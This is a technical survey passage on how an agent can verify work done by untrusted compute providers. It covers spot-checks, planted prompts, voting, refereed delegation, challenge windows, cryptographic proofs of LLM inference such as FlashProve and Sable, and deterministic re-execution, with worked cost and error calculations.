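An agent that uses the same provider repeatedly can throw out everything the provider has returned once it catches a single false result. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* calculates how many false results a cheating provider can still get accepted. If the agent checks each result with probability q, a provider that falsifies a share s of its n jobs goes uncaught with probability of about (1 − qs)ⁿ. On average, the share of its results that are both false and accepted is about s(1 − qs)ⁿ, which is greatest when s is near 1/(qn). With one result in ten checked and 50 jobs, the provider maximizes this share by falsifying about one job in five, which gets it to about 7 percent. With 500 jobs, the maximum is about 0.7 percent. A provider that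 can leave after a few jobs and come back under a new name mostly avoids this limit.

### Planted jobs with known answers

The agent can mix in jobs whose answers it already knows, instead of re-running jobs afterwards. Golle and Mironov proposed this in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001) for large searches split among many paid strangers. Suppose each provider searches a range of possible passwords for the one that gives a particular hash. Most ranges don't contain it, so a provider could report "nothing found" without searching and usually be right.

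To prevent this, the agent picks several passwords from the provider's range at random, hashes them, and adds the hashes to the list of targets. Golle and Mironov call these planted targets "ringers". The provider can't tell them from the real target, because nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to its input. A provider that searches only a fraction x of the range finds all r ringers with probability xʳ. If it searches half the range and there are ten ringers, this probability is one in 1,024. The agent should keep the number of ringers secret, since a provider that knew the number could stop as soon as it found the last one.

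Planted prompts work the same way for a model evaluation, but no hash disguises them. A provider may recognize a planted prompt because it comes from a published benchmark, because it is much shorter than the others, or because the agent has sent it to several accounts whose operators share the prompts they receive. With 60 planted prompts, the chance of catching a provider that falsifies 5 percent of its answers is 95 percent. That chance falls to about 79 percent if the provider recognizes half of the planted prompts, leaving only 30 useful, and to zero if it recognizes them all.

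The agent should avoid reusing planted prompts and draw them from the same source as the real ones. It still needs some trusted computing power to produce a genuine answer to each new planted prompt, but it can do this in advance and then check the provider's answers immediately. Re-running a sample of real prompts takes longer, but the provider can't tell which ones will be checked, because the agent chooses them after the provider has committed to its answers.

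### Voting among providers

An agent without a trusted machine can give the whole job to several providers and compare their answers. Suppose a share c of all providers is dishonest. In the worst case, they collude and all return the same false answer. (Cheats who don't coordinate would rarely invent the same 500 answers, but they could easily both report "pass". The agent should therefore compare full answers and not just verdicts.)

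If the agent picks two providers at random and requires them to agree, it accepts a false result only when both are dishonest, which happens with probability c², where c is the fraction of providers that are dishonest. At c = 20 percent, this is 4 percent. Both are honest 64 percent of the time, and in the remaining 32 percent they disagree and the agent has no result. Of the results it accepts, 4 in 68, or about 6 percent, are false.

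A majority of three providers is wrong if all three are dishonest or if exactly two are:

c³ + 3c²(1 − c) = 0.8% + 9.6% = 10.4%.

The agent accepts a false answer more often with three providers than with two because a majority of three always produces an answer, while two providers often produce none. Hiring a third provider only to break ties gives the same 10.4 percent chance of accepting a false answer. The first two are both dishonest 4 percent of the time. They disagree 32 percent of the time, and the tie-breaker returns the false answer in a fifth of those cases, which adds 6.4 percent. If the next action is hard to undo, the agent is safer stopping when the first two disagree.

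Adding more providers to the vote reduces the error slowly. If 20 percent of providers are dishonest, a majority vote among five is still wrong 5.8 percent of the time. Sarmenta estimates that reducing the error to one in a million at that level of dishonesty would take more than 32 times the work of a single run. If more than half of the providers are dishonest, extra votes increase the error. With 60 percent dishonest, a majority vote among three is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

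Sarmenta got much better results by combining votes with spot-checks. The method estimates the probability that each answer is right from how many workers agree on it and how many spot-checks those workers have passed. It repeats the job until the estimate is high enough. In simulations with 200 workers, it reached one error in a million with about three times the work of a single run. A variant that used the votes themselves as spot-checks took about two and a half times the work, even without banning the workers it caught. But each simulated worker built up a record over hundreds of jobs, and an agent that hires two unfamiliar machines for one evaluation has no such record to use.

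### When providers are not independent

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if hiring one dishonest provider doesn't make the next one more likely to be dishonest. Current systems rely on the same assumption. *VeriLLM* (2025) is a scheme for checking language-model output on networks of strangers' machines, and the proof behind its voting rule assumes that each voter is honest with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

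Common ownership breaks this assumption. Let p be the chance that both of the agent's providers belong to the same owner. If a share c of owners is dishonest, the chance that both answers are false is

pc + (1 − p)c².

At c = 20 percent, this probability is 4 percent if the owners are always different, 8 percent if one pair in four shares an owner, and 20 percent if every pair does. In the last case, the agent gains nothing by paying for a second answer. An attacker can raise p by creating Sybil identities.

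Honest providers can also fail together. In their paper on Verde, a method for checking machine-learning jobs, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) warn that providers may suffer related faults if they use the same third-party data center. Two providers might also share a faulty software library, or the agent might reach both through one router that alters both answers.

The agent can at least stop one provider from copying another by requiring each to send a salted hash of its answer before anyone reveals theirs. A provider that hasn't done the work then has no answer to hash, unless it arranged one with another provider beforehand.

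### Refereed delegation

When two providers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the agent can find out which. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how to do this with very little computation.

Suppose two providers run the same program, which has 1,024 steps, and report different outputs. Each provider hashes the complete state of the program, meaning everything in its memory and registers, at the start and after every step. It then commits to these hashes with a Merkle tree. Both providers started from the agent's input, so they agree on state 0, and they disagree on state 1,024. The agent asks both for the hash of the state halfway between. If the hashes match, it continues with the second half of the range. If they differ, it continues with the first half. Here is the search when one provider made its first false step at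 step 700:

| Question | State | Do the hashes match? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | no | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | yes | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 699 to 700 |

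After ten questions, the agent knows that the providers agree on state 699 and disagree on state 700. Acting as the referee, it runs step 700 itself from state 699 and rejects any provider whose state 700 doesn't match its result. A program with a million steps needs 20 questions, and one with a billion needs 30.

The referee doesn't need all of state 699. If the providers hash the program's memory as a Merkle tree, they can send only the values that the step reads and the hashes needed to check those values against the agreed state. Allen and colleagues explain that this design is unsuitable for neural networks, because the providers would have to update the tree every time the program writes to memory. Methods for neural networks therefore search for one disputed operation, such as a matrix multiplication, instead of one processor instruction.

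*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a journal paper by the same three researchers, proves that the agent gets the correct answer to any efficiently computable problem as long as at least one provider is honest. The proof assumes only that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. The search ends at a step where the providers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The honest provider's states are all correct, so the state they agree on is correct, and running the step from there gives the correct next state, which matches the honest provider's. The honest provider therefore wins whatever the other one answers. This holds even if the dishonest provider's states differ for a while and then match again, because the search still ends at such a step.

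With more than two providers, the agent can settle the disputes one pair at a time, and an honest provider survives every round. It then accepts a false result only if all the providers are dishonest. With independent providers, a fifth of whom collude, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Providers | False result accepted | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 2 | 4% | 32% |
| All three must agree | 3 | 0.8% | 48% |
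| Majority | 3 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Refereed delegation | 2 | 4% | 0% |
| Refereed delegation | 3 | 0.8% | 0% |

The 2013 paper also describes a prototype called Quin, which applied the method to ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers.

The agent in the example doesn't need a binary search, because its 500 prompts are separate jobs. It can send them all to two providers and, if any answers differ, re-run one of the disputed prompts and rely on the provider that answered it correctly for all the others. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses this rule to choose the better of two models. The rule deals with the single decisive false answer that 60 random checks would probably miss, because the providers' answers to that prompt will differ. If there are too many values to send, one provider can state the total for each half of them. The other provider identifies a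 half whose total is false, and they repeat this within that half until one value is left for the agent to check.

Comparing answers works only if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers return the same false answer, there is no dispute and the agent accepts it. Arun and colleagues point out that if the providers return different false answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the false output of the last. Winning a dispute therefore shows only that the other provider was wrong at the disputed step, not that the winner is honest.

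### Why honest answers must match exactly

In refereed delegation, nondeterminism can make an honest provider look fraudulent. If it makes two honest providers' numbers differ even slightly, their hashes differ from the first affected operation onwards. The search finds that operation, the agent re-runs it on its own hardware, and an honest provider loses the dispute because its chip rounds differently from the agent's. Random token choices are less of a problem because the agent can specify the seed that generates them.

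Some systems force every machine to do its arithmetic in the same order. *TAO* (2025), a method for settling disputes over neural networks, instead accepts small differences, up to a separate limit for each operation. Its referee can decide some cases from the known limits on rounding error. Where those limits are too loose to be useful, a committee re-runs the operation and votes. The outcome then depends on an honest majority of the committee, so one honest provider is no longer enough.

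When honest answers differ slightly, majority voting also needs a larger share of honest voters. In *VeriLLM*, an honest answer falls outside the accepted range with probability at most μ, and the proof requires the share of honest voters to be greater than 1/(2(1 − μ)²). This threshold is 50 percent when μ is zero and about 55 percent when μ is 5 percent.

### Accepting a result unless someone challenges it

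So far, the agent has settled every disagreement before acting. Many systems built on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, use an arrangement that takes less computation. One provider does the job, locks up a deposit and publishes the result. Anyone else can dispute the result during a fixed period called a challenge window, and if nobody does, it becomes final. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains that networks such as Arbitrum and Optimism accept results by default and search for a disputed step only after a challenge. An unchallenged job needs only one run, plus any checking that others choose to do.

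According to the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the drawback is that no result is final until the window closes. The test network of *AGNT2* (2026), a proposed blockchain for transactions between AI agents, has a 24-hour window. In the example, each hour of delay costs $200, so waiting 24 hours would cost $4,800. A second provider would cost a few dollars per GPU-hour and could work at the same time as the first. If the two agreed, the agent could act immediately.

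If the agent acts before the challenge window closes, a successful challenge may come too late. The provider loses its deposit, but the faulty model is already serving customers or the payment has already gone out. A challenge window is therefore most useful for actions that the agent can delay or reverse.

An unchallenged result is weaker evidence than two matching answers from independent providers, because the agent doesn't know whether anyone checked the result. If watchers re-run 5 percent of results at random, a single false one has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed. Watchers who never find anything wrong may stop checking.

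Watchers can only re-run a job if they have its inputs. *AGNT2* requires evidence that the data behind a large disputed block is available before the search for the disputed step can begin, so a provider can delay a challenge by withholding data. *EigenAI* publishes each request and answer in encrypted form, and only approved software inside trusted hardware can decrypt them. This keeps the agent's prompts private but still allows others to re-run the job.

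In EigenAI, one honest watcher can challenge a published answer but can't overturn it alone. A committee re-runs the job and votes on whether the answer is correct to the last byte. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposited money. An agent that referees a dispute between its own two providers doesn't need that assumption, because it can run the disputed step itself.

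## Measured cost of proving a language model's output

A proof of computation doesn't depend on a second provider's honesty, but producing one takes far more computation than running the job. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to hardware. Chip makers design AI processors for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime, with numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider must also commit to the intermediate values of the computation. In Sable, Solberg's proof system, a text of 4,096 tokens produces about 83 billion of these values, more than twice the number of weights in the model.

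### Early systems

zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. It ran on an A100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU. The proof covered one forward pass, in which the model reads a text and gives a score to every possible next token. A provider that proved each token of a 100-token reply this way would need 22 hours.

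In 2025, zkGPT produced a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that the input was only 32 tokens long.

DeepProve (2026) proves a whole reply at once. After the reply has been generated, the model can process the prompt and reply in a single pass. The scores at each position show which token should come next, so one proof can cover every token choice. On CPU servers, DeepProve reached 174 tokens per minute with GPT-2 and 86 with a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and its proofs took 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. At 174 tokens per minute, proving the two million tokens in the model-switching example would take eight days, even with a model as small as GPT-2.

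### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released in November 2026. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Part of such a model consists of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. Maverick therefore uses about 17 billion parameters per token, and the proving work grows with that number rather than with the total.

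Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 CPU cores. The GPU needs only 80 gigabytes of memory because FlashProve loads the weights a few layers at a time, but the machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of system RAM.

The speed depends on how many requests the provider proves together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports, from the project's performance guide, that the figure of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24, which take about 221 to 226 seconds each. A single request runs at about 17 tokens per second. An agent would therefore wait about a minute for one proof of 1,024 tokens and almost four minutes for a batch of 24, but the batch would use much less GPU time per request.

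These speeds count every token that the model reads. Under the default policy, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token, according to Solberg. The proof establishes that this token is the greedy choice, the one with the highest score. A batch of 24 proofs checks 24 choices, or about one every nine seconds. That is enough for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers. Checking a 500-token reply this way would take the provider 500 proofs and about 77 minutes. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but against a looser criterion than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, in which the model picks among likely tokens by chance.

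Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Before the first request, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proofs hide the weights, so a company can use the method for a closed model.

FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for serving models, running Maverick with 8-bit numbers on eight H100s. At the heaviest load the developers tested, the ratio rose to about 94. At the SkyPilot team's estimate of $2 per hour for an H100, a batch of 24 proofs costs about 12 cents, or half a cent per request.

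The release contains two proof checkers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Lean guarantees that the slow checker accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two checkers agreed on every test proof. An agent could run both before making a high-stakes decision.

### Sable

Sable, also from November 2026, handles longer texts and proves more about each reply, but its proofs are larger. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the rule that decides when the reply ends, and any random sampling. The agent supplies a number that helps fix the random choices, so a provider can't secretly generate several replies and return its favorite. The provider could still refuse to answer until a new number gives a reply it likes, so the agent should count refusals.

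Solberg measured Sable with Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory that rents for about $2.50 per hour.

| Texts in one proof | Proving time | Cost per text | Proof size | Checking time, one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 6.4 cents | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 4.4 cents | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 28 cents | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

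Proving four texts together takes less work per text than proving them separately because they share the work on the weights. But the prompts must all be the same length, and so must the replies. A single text of 16,384 tokens takes more work to prove than four short ones because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

Most of the test texts were random tokens followed by 16 generated ones, which no real user would send, so Solberg repeated the shortest test with text from Wikipedia. The proving time changed by only 0.2 seconds. Random sampling made no clear difference either. An agent can therefore estimate the proving time from the length of a text without knowing its content.

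Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Sable's own serving software. The ratio for a 4,096-token text is about 90 when the baseline is SGLang, a faster serving program that uses 8-bit numbers. This is close to FlashProve's figure, so Sable's apparent advantage (50 versus 72) comes mainly from the choice of baseline.

To compare systems on models of different sizes, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses. This gives about 30 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Newer GPUs account for part of the improvement over zkLLM. Sable takes longer on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, at 3.4 to 6.3 trillionths, partly because it has to commit to all 30.5 billion weights although each token uses only about a tenth of them.

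A startup called Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. That speed works out to about 0.6 trillionths of a second per token per parameter. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results and currently limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

Sable's proofs for the 500 diagnostic prompts in the example would cost $32 in GPU time, assuming that each prompt and its answer total 4,096 tokens. One GPU would take almost 13 hours, a delay that would cost about $2,570 at $200 per hour, so the agent should spread the work over more machines. With 25 GPUs, each newly rented machine would need roughly 24 minutes to compile Sable's code and about half an hour to prove 20 answers. The job would then take about 55 minutes and cost $57 in rent and $183 in delay. The agent would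 also have to download 66 GiB of proofs and check them, which would take 2.6 hours of processor time but could be divided among several cores.

### The price of exactness

FlashProve and Sable prove exact calculations, but ordinary serving software does not give exactly repeatable results. The provider therefore has to serve an integer version of the model. If it served the original, it could not prove any reply in which the two versions chose different tokens.

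To make the integer model, Sable rounds most of the numbers that go into a matrix multiplication to whole numbers from −127 to 127. The numbers in each row of a layer's inputs share one scale, a power of two. If a row contains 0.5, −0.3 and 0.011, units of 1/256 would turn 0.5 into 128, which is just too large, so Sable uses units of 1/128. The row becomes 64, −38 and 1, which stand for 0.5, −0.297 and 0.0078. Rounding leaves 0.5 unchanged but reduces 0.011 by more than a quarter.

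Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Both versions ranked the same next token as most likely at 86.3 percent of positions. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. About a third of this increase came from rounding the queries and keys, the numbers used in attention to calculate how much weight each earlier token gets.

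In this test, both models were given the same preceding text at every position. When each model generates its own reply, one differing token changes the context for every token after it. If each token had an independent 86.3 percent chance of matching, only 23 percent of ten-token replies would be identical, so an agent should expect the integer model to word its answers differently.

An answer can be worded differently and still be correct. On two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Solberg had improved the rounding for these models by choosing how to divide precision between queries and keys. This removed 53 percent of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 percent for Qwen3-32B, without adding work to the proving.

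FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit version of Maverick at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4 percent on another. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. FlashProve and Sable used different models, so FlashProve's lower disagreement rate does not show that it rounds more accurately than Sable.

A difference of 1.6 points would be eight answers out of 500. In the example, where a version needs 450 correct answers to pass, the integer model could pass with 452 when the original would have failed with 444. An agent that tests the integer version but deploys the original needs a margin for this difference, in addition to any margin for cheating. Deploying the integer version avoids the problem, but it runs more slowly. For a 4,096-token text with 16 generated tokens, Sable's software took 1.86 seconds, compared with roughly 1.1 seconds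 for SGLang.

The integer model also has no defined output if an intermediate value grows too large for its permitted range. Even an honest provider can't produce a proof in that case, so a dishonest one could withhold a proof and falsely claim that this happened. When the weights are public, the agent can itself run the prompt through the integer model to check the claim.

### Checking only part of the computation

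*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to avoid the integer model altogether. Despite its name, it comes from an independent researcher, not Anthropic. The provider runs its usual software, records intermediate values and commits to the record. A hash then selects random parts of the computation, and for each part the provider proves that the recorded output is close enough to the correct result for the recorded inputs. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, the tolerance only has to allow for the rounding in one operation. In calibration runs on five models, honest work passed every check, over about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows from other operations.

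By default, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each random check has at least an even chance of finding an error, so the probability that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that privately tries 2⁶⁴ versions of the record has at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of passing. The system runs three such groups of checks, 315 in total. Lowering the tolerated share of errors to 10 percent takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

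This should catch a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model, because nearly all of the computation would then be wrong. It gives little protection against a provider that wants to change the agent's decision, since replacing one token can turn "fail" into "pass". Song also describes how a provider could evade the checks by setting the internal values for the earlier part of a prompt to zero after the first few layers. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could save 92 percent of the computation on that part, while only about 4 percent of the computation would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers.

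FlashProve-Next is still slower than Sable in practice. It took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, in a mode with 153 checks and a weaker guarantee. Sable needs 92.5 seconds for a model more than fifty times as large.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the full proof with random checks. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The agent then picks random paths through the network, and the provider reveals the values along them so that the agent can check each step. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, this method reduced proving times that had been on the order of minutes.

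Checking a few paths should be enough to detect that the provider ran a different model, because almost every value would fail to match the committed weights. A targeted change is much harder to find. If the provider alters one value in one layer and computes everything after it honestly, every other step is consistent, so the agent catches the change only if a path passes through the altered value. If a layer has 5,120 values and each path passes through one of them at random, 1,000 paths have only an 18 percent chance of finding it.

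### Checking while the model runs

An agent can also check every matrix product during generation, using a version of Freivalds' check. In Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues (unrelated to the Llama model of the same name), the provider does no work beyond generating the text. By comparison, FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove a single token of Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt. Maverick's client used at most 7 gigabytes of memory in tests with Qwen3-32B and Llama 4.

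This kind of check mainly requires the agent to compute the non-linear steps itself and to receive the matrix products. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-32B, the products contain about 4.7 million numbers per token. At four bytes per number, the agent would receive about 76 gigabytes for a 4,096-token text, compared with 135 MiB for a Sable proof. The check therefore suits an agent with a very fast connection to the provider.

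Slalom multiplies the weights by a secret vector in advance, which requires reading the entire model. An agent without room for the model could hire a second server to do this. Suppose the weights are the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the agent's secret vector is (2, 5). The second server, B, multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 5, adds them, and returns (17, 24). The agent then sends the input (1, 3) to server A, which returns the correct product, (7, 15). The agent computes 2 × 7 + 5 × 15 = 89 from A's answer and 17 × 1 + 24 × 3 = 89 from B's. The results match, so it accepts A's answer.

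If A had returned (7, 16), the first sum would have been 94 and the agent would have rejected the answer. But if B had told A the secret, A could have returned (12, 13), which also gives 89. The agent therefore has to assume that the servers don't collude and don't use the same wrong weights. If both had quantized the model in the same way, the check would pass even if they had never communicated.

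Server B does much less work than a second provider that repeats the whole job. Server B uses each weight once, which takes about as much arithmetic as generating one token, and the agent can reuse the result for many requests.

### Comparison

The provider's computing overhead in the table below was measured on different models and machines, so the table is more useful for comparing what each method establishes than for ranking the methods by speed.

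| Method | What the check establishes | Cost to the provider | Proof size | Checking time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 s on an A100 | Under 200 kB | Seconds at most | Hard problems on elliptic curves |
| DeepProve | Every token of a reply from GPT-2 or Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 0.34 to 0.94 s per token on CPUs | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Agent accepts an integer model |
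| FlashProve, default policy | The greedy token after 1,024 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 s | Secure hash function; agent accepts an integer model |
| Sable | Every token of a reply from Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 50 times its own serving software, about 90 times SGLang | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | Secure hash function; agent accepts an integer model; public weights |
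| FlashProve-Next, default thresholds | Less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens are wrong | 450 s for Qwen3-0.6B | 8 MiB | 10 ms for one type of 8 MiB proof | Secure hash function; rounding stays within stated limits |
| Random paths | The opened values are consistent with each other | A commitment to all intermediate values | Grows with the number of paths | Grows with the number of paths | Secure hash function; errors are widespread |
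| Checking during generation | Every matrix product is right | No extra computation, but heavy data transfer | No separate proof | Spread over the generation | Agent computes the other steps and has check data from the right weights |
| Second server prepares the check | Every matrix product matches the second server's weights | As above, plus about one token's work for the second server | No separate proof | Spread over the generation | Servers neither collude nor share the same wrong weights |

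## Experiments on re-running a language model to check its output

Re-running a job takes far less computation than proving it was done correctly, but two honest runs of a language model often produce different text. The agent therefore needs a way to make honest runs identical or to distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by fraud.

### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but most of the numbers inside a language model come from thousands of additions.

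The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. A kernel may split a long sum into pieces so that several of the GPU's cores can work on it at once and then add up the pieces. The best split depends on the chip's cores and instructions, and on the batch, meaning the requests that the server processes together. When a batch is small, the kernel cuts each sum into more pieces to use cores that would otherwise sit idle.

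Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the main reason one server gives different answers to the same prompt. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, which the agent can't see or control. The kernels that generate text don't depend on the order in which cores finish, although engineers often blame that order for the variation. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

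The lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. It got 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common reply appeared 78 times, so an agent that accepted only identical text would reject more than nine in ten honest re-runs.

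Both birthplaces are correct, but rounding can also change a test score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changes a model's responses. Reasoning models, which write out a long argument before they answer, are affected most, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different argument and answer. In the model-switching example, a version whose score is close to the pass mark could pass on one honest machine and fail on another.

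### Making honest runs identical

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 for one batch and into a different number of groups for another. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 tokens make three full groups and a last group of 232. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

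The new kernels are slower. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds instead of 26. The lab had done little to optimize the kernels, and an earlier version took 55 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the method into the serving program SGLang. The method doesn't make outputs match across different GPU models or software versions.

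*LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, objects that batch-invariant kernels slow a server for all its customers, even if only a few need repeatable answers. It proposes generating tokens speculatively and then verifying them. The objection matters less to an agent that rents a whole machine. It could even keep the ordinary kernels and send its prompts in fixed batches, because a server that processes exactly the same requests together gives the same answers. Fixed batches are much slower, though, because the server can't fill free capacity with new requests as they arrive.

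EigenAI fixes more of the setup. Each request specifies the GPU model, the driver, the software and the random seed, and the system's own kernels always add in one order. *EigenAI* puts these kernels at 95 to 98 percent of the speed of Nvidia's standard library on the H100 generation of GPUs. This figure covers matrix arithmetic rather than a whole service, so it isn't comparable with the 62 percent above. (Thinking Machines Lab's matrix kernels, taken alone, lost about 20 percent.)

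EigenAI's developers ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed each prompt together with the token scores and the reply. Every hash matched over 10,000 runs. During testing they also found mismatches caused by faulty memory, which they dealt with by turning on error correction. Ten thousand matches are still compatible with a mismatch rate of up to about 0.03 percent. At that rate, about one in seven honest 500-answer jobs would contain a mismatch, so an agent should re-run a mismatched prompt before accusing anyone of cheating.

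Hashes from an A100 never matched those from an H100. The scores differed by only about one ten-millionth, which would seldom change a token but is enough to change the hash. EigenAI therefore requires the provider and the verifier to use the same GPU model. Verde, the refereed delegation system by Arun and colleagues, uses reproducible operators that fix the order of additions across GPU models, so two parties with different cards can get identical results. However, the fixed order is not always the fastest for a given card.

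When honest runs are identical, the agent can compare hashes, and a single changed token exposes a false reply. But this only works if the provider uses the prescribed kernels, and often the prescribed hardware. An agent that buys tokens from a hosted service can rarely require either, so it needs a check that tolerates small differences.

### Checking a whole reply in one pass

A verifier that re-runs a job can, like DeepProve, put the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass. This is faster than generating the reply, because during generation the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

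Estimates of how much faster it is to check a reply than to generate it vary widely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times as fast. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU often processes three to five times as many tokens per second when checking. Part of the difference comes from how busy the provider's server is. A busy server generates many replies at once and fetches the weights once for all of them, which reduces the verifier's speed advantage.

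*VeriLLM* puts the overhead of verification at about 1 percent of inference, but its timings for a 7-billion-parameter model are somewhat higher. With a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33, or 2.6 percent. Recording the result on a blockchain took another 15 milliseconds. Several verifiers work at the same time, so the total GPU time is greater than these delays suggest. The paper links the 1 percent to a formula that divides the prompt's length by the combined length of the prompt and reply. For this test the formula would give 80 percent, so the timings are a better guide.

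The saving disappears when replies are very short. If the answer to a test question is a single letter, the model generates it in one pass over the prompt, and checking it repeats that whole pass. For long replies, an agent with one trusted GPU could check the work of perhaps three to five rented GPUs, or more if it checks only a sample.

### Fingerprints of internal values

TOPLOC compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally, from just before the model scores the possible next tokens. There are several thousand for each position in the text. The provider sends a compact record of the largest ones because rounding affects them least. Small activations often result from two large numbers almost cancelling, so a tiny error in either number can change them completely.

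For every 32 new tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations and notes their positions and values. Sending the positions would take more space than sending the values, so the provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Suppose there were only two points, with the value 7 at position 2 and the value 13 at position 5. The polynomial 3 + 2x passes through both, so the provider would send only the coefficients 3 and 2. A verifier that found its own largest activations at positions 2 and 5 would put those positions into the polynomial, get 7 and 13, and compare them with its own values. A real fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, made up of 128 two-byte coefficients and a two-byte number needed to decode them. The fingerprints for the two million tokens in the example would total at most 17 megabytes.

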